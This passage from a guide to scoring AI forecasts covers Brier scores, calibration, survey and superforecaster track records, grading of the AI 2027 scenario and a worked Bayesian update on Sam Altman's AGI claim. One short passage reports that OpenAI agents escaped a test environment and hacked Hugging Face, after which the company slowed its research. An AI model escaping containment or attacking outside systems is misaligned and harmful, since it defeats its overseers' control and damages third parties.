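Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of an event, $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

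Suppose two people predict that a company will release a household robot by June, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%. If the robot doesn't appear, the 90% forecast gets a penalty of $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$, and the 60% forecast gets $(0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.36$. If it does appear, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.16. Forecasting 90% instead of 60% therefore reduces the penalty by 0.15 if the robot appears and increases it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so it lowers the expected penalty only if the robot's chance of appearing is above 75%.

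Forecasters also do best under this formula when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about 70 happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If companies meet a quarter of their announced launch dates, a person who gives every date a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which dates will be met. That person's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.19. Someone who gives 90% to the dates that companies go on to meet, and 10% to the others, scores 0.01.

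Showing that a forecaster is poorly calibrated takes a fair number of forecasts. A forecaster who says 90% twenty times and is right 14 times is almost certainly overconfident, since a calibrated one would do that badly only about once in 90 tries. But this assumes the forecasts succeed or fail independently. One strong new model can raise scores on ten benchmarks in the same month, so ten correct forecasts about AI may reflect only one good guess.

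Two forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, show how the score treats opposite errors. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lists one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025. None did, so he gets a penalty of 0.36. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, which would give him a penalty of 0.86. McLau's forecast looked too optimistic at the end of 2025, but it was closer to its outcome than Todd's.

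### Simon, Minsky and the twenty-year forecast

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That is close to the definition of high-level machine intelligence used in modern surveys, and no machine had met it by 1985 or has met it since.

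The most extreme early prediction may be a misquotation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists the quote without mentioning the dispute. A careful scorer would mark it as doubtful. Doing so would barely improve Minsky's record, because he had also written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

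Famous failures could be unrepresentative, so in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a larger collection of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer, from experts and non-experts alike, was that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts disagreed widely, and as a group their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

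This is a good reason to give an expert's date for AGI little more weight than anyone else's, at least for the period studied. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012. Forecasters then also had few measurements of general ability from which to extrapolate. Forecasters today have years of benchmark scores, and their forecasts can be checked much sooner.

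### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey asked people at the start of 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's own posts and newsletter. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

| Measure | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
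|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30, so the group clearly had some forecasting skill. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest tasks. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that can break into computers attracts scrutiny. Others, who said the benchmark was hard, didn't extrapolate the trend.

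SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained this, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit implied that about 16% of the problems were faulty. If so, the respondents had misjudged the test more than the technology, because a model would need luck or memorised answers to reach the forecast score of 88%.

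The revenue question started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. OpenAI raised three of the ratings, and the median respondent had given those increases probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but people who forecast benchmarks well may do no better than chance at predicting a company's decisions.

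### Superforecasters, experts and Todd

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted risks to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that have since come due.

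Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability they assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both much worse than answering 50% every time. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in clean technology, so their low forecasts for AI didn't come from a general habit of expecting little change. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters'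 was $4.50, but the price was $7.50.

Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than simple predictions that nothing would change or that the trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend. The median of a large group is usually a better guide than a favourite expert, and it's worth comparing that median with a straight-line projection.

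Todd's review from October 2026 covers 18 months of more recent forecasts and reaches a similar ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had $100 billion by July.

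Todd scored himself as well, using forecasts he made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
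| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion for two of them in July 2026 |

He counts the first two as misses and the other three as within the ranges he gave, although those three weren't yet due when he wrote. Revenue is the only prediction he thinks may have been too optimistic. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary of forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, but not about the economy as a whole.

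### The forecast of 2054 for mathematics

Forecasters made their largest shared error in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers up to that time. In the 2023 edition, the estimate was 27 years away, or about 2050, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported. The expected date had therefore moved later during a year of rapid progress.

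Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did better. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The penalties for 60%, 81% and 30% are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49. Spread evenly over 15 years, though, a 60% chance is 4% a year, and the apparent solution came within roughly the first year, so even the median forecast implies that the timing was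 a surprise.

Todd says his own 7% came partly from his belief that solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, was quite different from having a new idea. That belief was reasonable in 2025, and many people who study AI shared it.

### How AI 2027 has held up

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then far surpass people. The scenario gives many numbers for specific dates, so it is easier to grade than most warnings or promises.

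AI 2027's creators grade the scenario by pace. If it has something happening after 10 months and it takes 20, events are moving at 50% of the scenario's pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives an example. The scenario projected a certain score on OSWorld, a test of computer chores, for August 2025, and a system that used GPT-5 passed that score on 3 October. The forecast failed on a strict reading. Measured from the scenario's publication, the pace was 82% if "August" means the last day of the month and 66% if it means the first.

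Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was particularly slow. They had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion in October instead of June.

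The estimated pace depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by first grouping the predictions by subject. Averaging the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For METR's 80% time horizon, the pace was 104% compared with a central run of their original model, but 66% compared with the curve they had published, which contained an error. They disclosed all of this, and the same page has numbers that could be quoted either for or against the scenario.

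The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had also removed some old questions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which may explain part of the rise. Its largest error was about public concern, which a survey showed had barely changed. It had also predicted a consolidation of China's AI projects, which had apparently not happened.

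By November the main worry was that the group had underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress there by a factor of 1.7, which would put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that forecast would get a Brier score of about 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. But METR's estimate is still too uncertain for a final score.

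Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has a longer record of predictions than most. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected developers to care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer, with several copies checking one another's work. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, two years later than it did.

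Other predictions in the essay failed. Kokotajlo thought new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He says his predictions about chip factories didn't include enough numbers to judge properly. He also expected AI propaganda to split people of different politics into separate online worlds, each with its own technology, and concedes that he was probably wrong. Even so, few people described 2026 this well in 2021, and the interview is good evidence that reasoning through the next obvious step can work five years ahead.

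### Company leaders and sceptics by the same rules

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence by the end of 2026 "for sure" | Not reached by early December 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed for code in general |
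| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Missed, according to the AI Forecast Ledger |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Right, or a few months early |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system does more than four tasks on a set list by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Ed Zitron, November 2024 | Meta is "kind of a dying company" | No date; Meta has grown quickly |

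Musk's two forecasts differ in confidence, which a hit-or-miss table doesn't show. If "probably" means 60%, the 2024 forecast scores 0.36. "For sure" is close to 100%, so the 2025 forecast will score nearly 1, the worst possible score, unless an AI is smarter than any human at anything by 31 December. In 2020 he had also told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. His date has stayed at 2025 or 2026, unlike the forecasts that are always twenty years away. If such an AI appears in 2028, he will have been only a little early. His other technology forecasts give less reason for patience. In 2019, for example, he predicted a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020.

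Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true depends on whose code is counted and how. Taylor judges it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure. That seems right, since the MIT study of developers found that the amount of code had grown far faster than the amount of software. Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. His original forecast had no such limit, so he shouldn't get full credit for the narrower version. But anyone who took the forecast as a sign that programming was about to change a great deal was better prepared than someone who ignored it.

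Anthropic has made another forecast that will be easier to grade. It expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that can match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface that a person at a computer can, and work by itself for days or weeks.

Ed Zitron, one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry, has a weaker record. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu examines a talk in which Zitron said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI out of desperation. But Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and was 30% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Over the same periods, revenue rose 15% and 23% at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 17% and 18% at Microsoft.

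"Dying" has no deadline, so like an undated promise of AGI, it can't be scored. But the claim that the companies didn't know how to grow was about the present, and their accounts contradict it. Luu also objects to Zitron's reasoning, which relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's traffic when Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall. Luu points out that good reasoning can lead to a wrong prediction and bad reasoning to a right one, so it helps to read the argument as well as check the result.

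Marcus's record is more mixed. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had bet on how many of ten difficult tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor grades this as correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks. But when Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus also predicted that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". That prediction is due for grading at the end of the month.

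Marcus has predicted AI's reliability across varied tasks well, but its performance on the hardest mathematics badly. That record is a reason to take his forecasts seriously on whether AI will cope with messy everyday work, and to discount them on what AI can do at its best.

### Why scorecards disagree

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026, and one had come true. The four failures were Musk's 2024 forecast, the forecasts by Amodei and Altman, and one by Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists. This could suggest that prominent people are wrong about AI 80% of the time, but Todd looked at much the same period and concluded that company leaders were only slightly too early. Both findings can be right because the Ledger and Todd chose different predictions and graded them differently.

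The ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, and loud predictions tend to be extreme. Taylor found that most of the forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic, and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Predictions of an ordinary year rarely make headlines. Todd relies more on surveys and panels, where everyone answers the same questions and cautious answers count too.

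The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is an extreme case of selection, because it has categories for false and open predictions but none for predictions that came true. It also has no natural place for people who expected too little progress. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in less than two. The archive also lists some statements that weren't forecasts as failed predictions. For example, it includes Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 statement that better-than-human perception and general cognition was "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years.

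Five settled predictions are also very few. If they were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The list can change too. AI Forecast Ledger's August issue had 12 predictions and its September issue had 11, with the same five settled.

Whether a prediction is scored as right can depend on how literally the scorer reads it. Hinton said in 2016 that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger tests this by whether AI had displaced radiologists, citing the rise in their number in the United States from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That rise is good evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't directly test whether AI reads scans better, since hospitals might employ more radiologists even if it did.

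Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce, and a prediction that something may happen can't strictly fail. A scorer could exclude it or assign it a probability, perhaps 50%, which would make the penalty 0.25. The ledger marks it "missed", which is the harshest of the three options.

The ledger's single success is odd for the same reason. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as having predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The prediction comes from a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, who recorded in 2022 that Yudkowsky had given odds of at least 16% and he himself had given 8%. Yudkowsky was closer and deserved to win the bet, but he had thought AI would probably not win the medal. At 16%, his forecast gets a penalty of 0.71, which is worse than the penalty for Musk's "probably".

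Even people who grade themselves carefully have trouble scoring a prediction when it's unclear whether it came true. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter about the future of AI, listed five tasks it gave AI an 80% chance of doing during 2026 and five it gave a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had done three of the five likelier tasks, including getting a perfect score at the olympiad. It was unclear whether AI had managed to organise a child's birthday party, and it had not quite made a coherent four-minute film.

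The hardest forecast to judge was the newsletter's 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI had produced the mathematics, but some readers doubted that it could write the paper. If the year had ended then, with the party and the film counted as failures, the ten forecasts would have had a Brier score of 0.16 if the paper was one too and 0.22 if it was a success. That one judgement could have removed two-thirds of the forecaster's lead over someone who said 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

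Much of the remaining disagreement is over predictions that came true late. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months. A scorer who counts only hits and misses would fail nearly all such predictions, while one who measures delay would find most of them less than a year late. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and many companies use agents. Allowing an extra year and reading Amodei and Altman generously could therefore raise the ledger's result from one in five to three in five, though Musk and Hinton would still fail.

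A forecast of six months that takes eighteen is off by a factor of three, which is not much better than Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was off by a factor of four. But a business that prepares for a change one year too early loses some money, while one that prepares 29 years too early has probably closed by the time the change comes. The penalty for lateness should therefore depend on what someone would have done with the forecast, and a scorecard should state it before grading starts.

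### Short-run records and AGI dates

Knowing who forecasts next year's benchmarks well may not help us much in judging when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks to humanity. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

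People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI because they differ on how much the benchmarks matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about what follows from a high score, so more correct forecasts of scores wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

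A person's record is most useful for judging new claims that resemble their old ones in subject and time span. Todd's rule of six to 18 months comes from predictions about the near future. If a leader says AGI is ten years away, the same multiplier of one to three would give a range of 10 to 30 years, but nobody has yet been able to test it on predictions that far ahead.

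## Revising your own forecast after a claim

In August 2026 Sam Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. As of 6 December, that deadline is 25 days away. The forecast is good to practise on because a reader has to choose a probability before anyone knows the answer.

### What Altman said in August and afterwards

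The forecast changed as it spread from Heath's interview, where it was about Altman's opinion. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), a newsletter issue for AI engineers, predicted a company announcement, in which OpenAI would "declare AGI achieved internally" by December. A popular Reddit post that the newsletter summarised was about the technology itself, and said only that OpenAI would achieve AGI this year.

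Altman's other statements show how loosely he uses such words. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said in July that the singularity had arrived, and defines the singularity as AI surpassing humans. If he meant the same thing, he was claiming in July that AI had surpassed people and in August that it had not quite matched them. Information Age reported that he said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", in a podcast interview released on 1 September. Axios (2026) reported that he told customers at a preview of GPT-6 Astra that he expected it to be the first model to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

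He has also given a reason the date could slip. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* says OpenAI then slowed parts of its research and delayed a major training run. Altman told Axios that progress on safety would probably set the company's pace from now on. In mid-September, he repeated that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But the hack came before the *TIME* interview, so his date may already allow for the delay.

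### Splitting the forecast in two

Altman's forecast is about his own opinion of a system that outsiders can't see. It is easier to work with as two questions:

1. Will Altman say publicly by 31 December 2026, without hedging, that OpenAI has an internal system he considers AGI?
2. Would a named outside judge, with access to that system, find that it meets criteria written down beforehand?

The answer to the first question can easily be yes when the answer to the second is no, because Altman chooses his own standard. A declaration no longer affects OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and he has said it would have no significance. He might be impressed by a system that proves theorems but can't keep a company's accounts. The reverse is also possible. He dislikes the term AGI, and because OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, its lawyers might prefer him to say nothing even if the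 system is very good.

"Sort of" doesn't count as a yes to the first question. Greg Brockman's statement in September that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI doesn't count either, because the question is about Altman.

The second question needs a named judge because outsiders will always disagree about the answer. The research firm Forrester has already accepted that Astra is AGI, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It also accuses Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts by relying on ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. The rest of this example uses the standard in OpenAI's charter, restricted to work done at a computer.

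The other difficulty is access to the model. According to Latent Space, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in August that could help. Outsiders test a model in a secure environment where they don't see its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the company doesn't see their questions. Without an arrangement like this, the second question may have no answer by the deadline.

### A starting estimate from outside OpenAI

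It is best to choose a starting probability from sources that don't depend on the claim. These are some of the available estimates:

| Who, and when asked | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents, start of 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | Half expected it by 2030 |
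| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The last two rows come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in June 2026. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus update their medians continually, so a reader can add the current figure and the question's exact criteria.

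Much of the spread comes from differences between the events being forecast. A forecast for "every occupation" depends on whichever occupation is hardest to automate. If 20 independent groups of occupations each had a 95% chance of being automatable by some year, there would be only a 36% chance that all 20 were, but most of them almost certainly would be.

Other details also affect the forecast date. The panel's medians assume that the event happens this century, so they are earlier than the medians of people who think it may not. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the course of events its creators thought most likely, which comes earlier than their median. Two questions about nearly the same event can also get very different answers, as with the 2047 and 2116 results.

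A median of 2050 doesn't directly give the chance for the last four months of 2026. A rough conversion assumes that the event is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already. If the median is $m$ years away, the chance within $t$ years is

$$P = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

With $m = 24$ and $t = 1/3$, this gives about 1%. The formula agrees fairly well with the 2023 survey. A median 24 years away implies an 11% chance within four years, and the researchers gave 10% by 2027. The formula's estimate could still be too low for the panel, because a median doesn't show whether some members expect the event very soon.

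### How far to shift for recent underestimates

Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, so the 1% is probably too low. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% more than three years before then. Even the fast-progress scenario in *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

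Subtracting the size of an old error from a new date doesn't work. The researchers' forecast for a famous mathematical problem was about 28 years too late, but taking 28 years from 2050 gives 2022. It makes more sense to ask what would follow if progress were some multiple of the pace the panel expects:

| Actual pace | Median becomes | Chance in the last four months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As the panel expects | 2050 | 1% |
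| Twice as fast | 2038 | 2% |
| Three times as fast | 2034 | 3% |
| 17 times as fast | Late 2027 | 15% |

The last row applies the error from mathematics, where an event that researchers expected in about 30 years seems to have taken less than two. That correction is too large for work in general, because mathematics suits AI unusually well and most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP. The panel also answered in spring 2026, when its members had seen much of the recent progress and could adjust for it.

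Correcting by a factor of two or three seems reasonable. That moves the median by more than a decade but raises the chance for the end of 2026 only to 2% or 3%. A somewhat higher figure is defensible because the charter's standard is easier than the panel's: it requires *most* work and doesn't mention the 90th percentile. However, none of the six public models that Epoch AI tested in November met its employee standard on any task. OpenAI's internal systems may be considerably better, as the recent mathematical results suggest.

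*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a sharp change of mood this year. It concludes that no clear evidence has settled the main debates between "AGI bulls" and "AGI bears".

### Updating by likelihood ratio

Evidence should move a forecast by as much as it favours one answer over the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The rule for using it works with odds:

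$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** The hypothesis is that by 31 December OpenAI will have an internal system that meets the written criteria. The starting probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which is higher than the panel's answers suggest but keeps the arithmetic simple.

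The first piece of evidence is Altman's forecast. Suppose he would make it 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true, and 60% of the time if it were false. The 60% is high because he has often said that AGI is close. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* (2024) reported one such claim. In January 2025 he suggested that AGI might arrive during a presidential term that ends in January 2029, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. But a forecast with a deadline four months away is riskier to make than a vague one, so the figure is no higher than 60%. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or a probability of 14%.

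The second piece of evidence is a strong result on a private test, whose questions the system can't have seen in training. Suppose such a result would appear 60% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 6, and the odds become 9 to 9, a probability of 50%.

Counting imaginary cases gives the same answers:

| Out of 1,000 cases | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Probability |
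|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Altman makes the forecast | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| The private test also goes well | 54 | 54 | 50% |

The test result moves the forecast much more than Altman's statement does, even though it is less likely than the statement if the hypothesis is true (60% compared with 90%). This is because the result would be much less likely than the statement if the hypothesis were false. If Altman were 90% likely to make the same forecast whether or not the hypothesis was true, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 10%.

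A forecaster also has to update after a disappointing test. With the same numbers, a weak result would happen 40% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so it lowers the probability from 14% to 7%. Before the test, the forecaster should expect a strong result about 17% of the time and a weak one 83% of the time. The probability would be 50% after a strong result and 7% after a weak one, and the average weighted by those chances is the original 14%, so a forecaster who expects a test to raise their probability on average should raise it now.

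The starting point matters as much as the evidence:

| Start | After the forecast | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 3% | 4% | 22% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% |

The likelihoods are also guesses, so it helps to try others. If a system that fails the criteria had a 30% chance of doing well on the private test, the 10% forecast in the example would rise to 25%. The chance could easily be that high if the test covered only programming and the criteria covered most computer-based work. Giving the result as "between 25% and 50%" is more honest than giving 50% alone.

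### One claim, many reports

The most common mistake in updating is to count the same evidence several times. If a reader sees five articles about Altman's forecast and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each, the probability rises from 10% to 46%, nearly as high as it rose after the private test, even though all five articles report the same forecast.

A repeated claim can be harder to spot when the words differ. Heath conducted both the *TIME* interview and the podcast in which Altman said AGI was "sort of" here, so the two may reflect the same conversations. On 6 September, Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra, the model Brockman had praised three days earlier. According to Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

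The likelihoods for a new statement should therefore depend on earlier statements. Once Altman has said that OpenAI is close to AGI, Brockman is probably hardly any more likely to say the same if it's true than if it's false, because they lead the same company and see the same systems. A statement from an evaluator who had tested the system independently would add much more evidence. Likewise, ten sceptics who all cite the same failed demonstration provide only one piece of evidence.

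### Keeping a forecast log

A log prevents people from misremembering what they expected. A spreadsheet with six columns is enough: the claim, the criteria, the probability, the date, what would change it, and the outcome. This is how the two questions about Altman's forecast might look, turned sideways to fit and with illustrative probabilities:

| | Will Altman say so? | Would an outside judge agree? |
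|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI | The same system meets the charter's standard for computer work |
| Criteria | An unhedged public statement by 31 December 2026 | A named evaluator tests the system as it was on that date, against a written standard |
| Probability and date | 26 August: 40%. 6 December: 15%, if he hasn't said it | 26 August: 3% before reading the claim, 4% after |
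| What would change it | A launch event, a share prospectus, a further delay | Outside access, results on hidden tasks |
| Outcome | Fill in on 1 January 2027 | Fill in by 30 June 2027, or write "untested" |

The first probability falls because time has passed. If the 40% was spread evenly over the 127 days from 26 August, about 8 points of it belong to the last 25 days. The chance that he would say nothing before then was 68%, so the remaining chance is 8/68, or 12%. The log has 15% because companies tend to announce things at launches and just before their own deadlines.

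If Altman has not spoken by 31 December, that would settle the first question but would be weak evidence about how far away AGI is. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. At the same ratio, a four-month forecast would take four to 12 months, which here means between the end of December 2026 and late August 2027. A reader who uses this rule should add a new row for August 2027 now and leave the old deadline unchanged.

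Old entries should stay in the log, with each new probability and a brief reason added below them. Todd looked back at his slow forecasts and traced them to two mistakes. He reports that his forecasts had become more accurate by the end of 2025, after he corrected both.

### What to watch, and how often

Some future events would be much more informative than another declaration:

- An outside evaluator gets access to OpenAI's internal system and publishes results on hidden tasks.
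- A model meets Epoch AI's employee standard on several kinds of work, or completes most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a paying client's standard.
- A model keeps what it learns from one week to the next without a person supplying notes.
- OpenAI describes its progress towards AGI in a share prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits.
- Scores on new work tests stay flat for a year while companies keep spending more. This would be a reason to move dates later.

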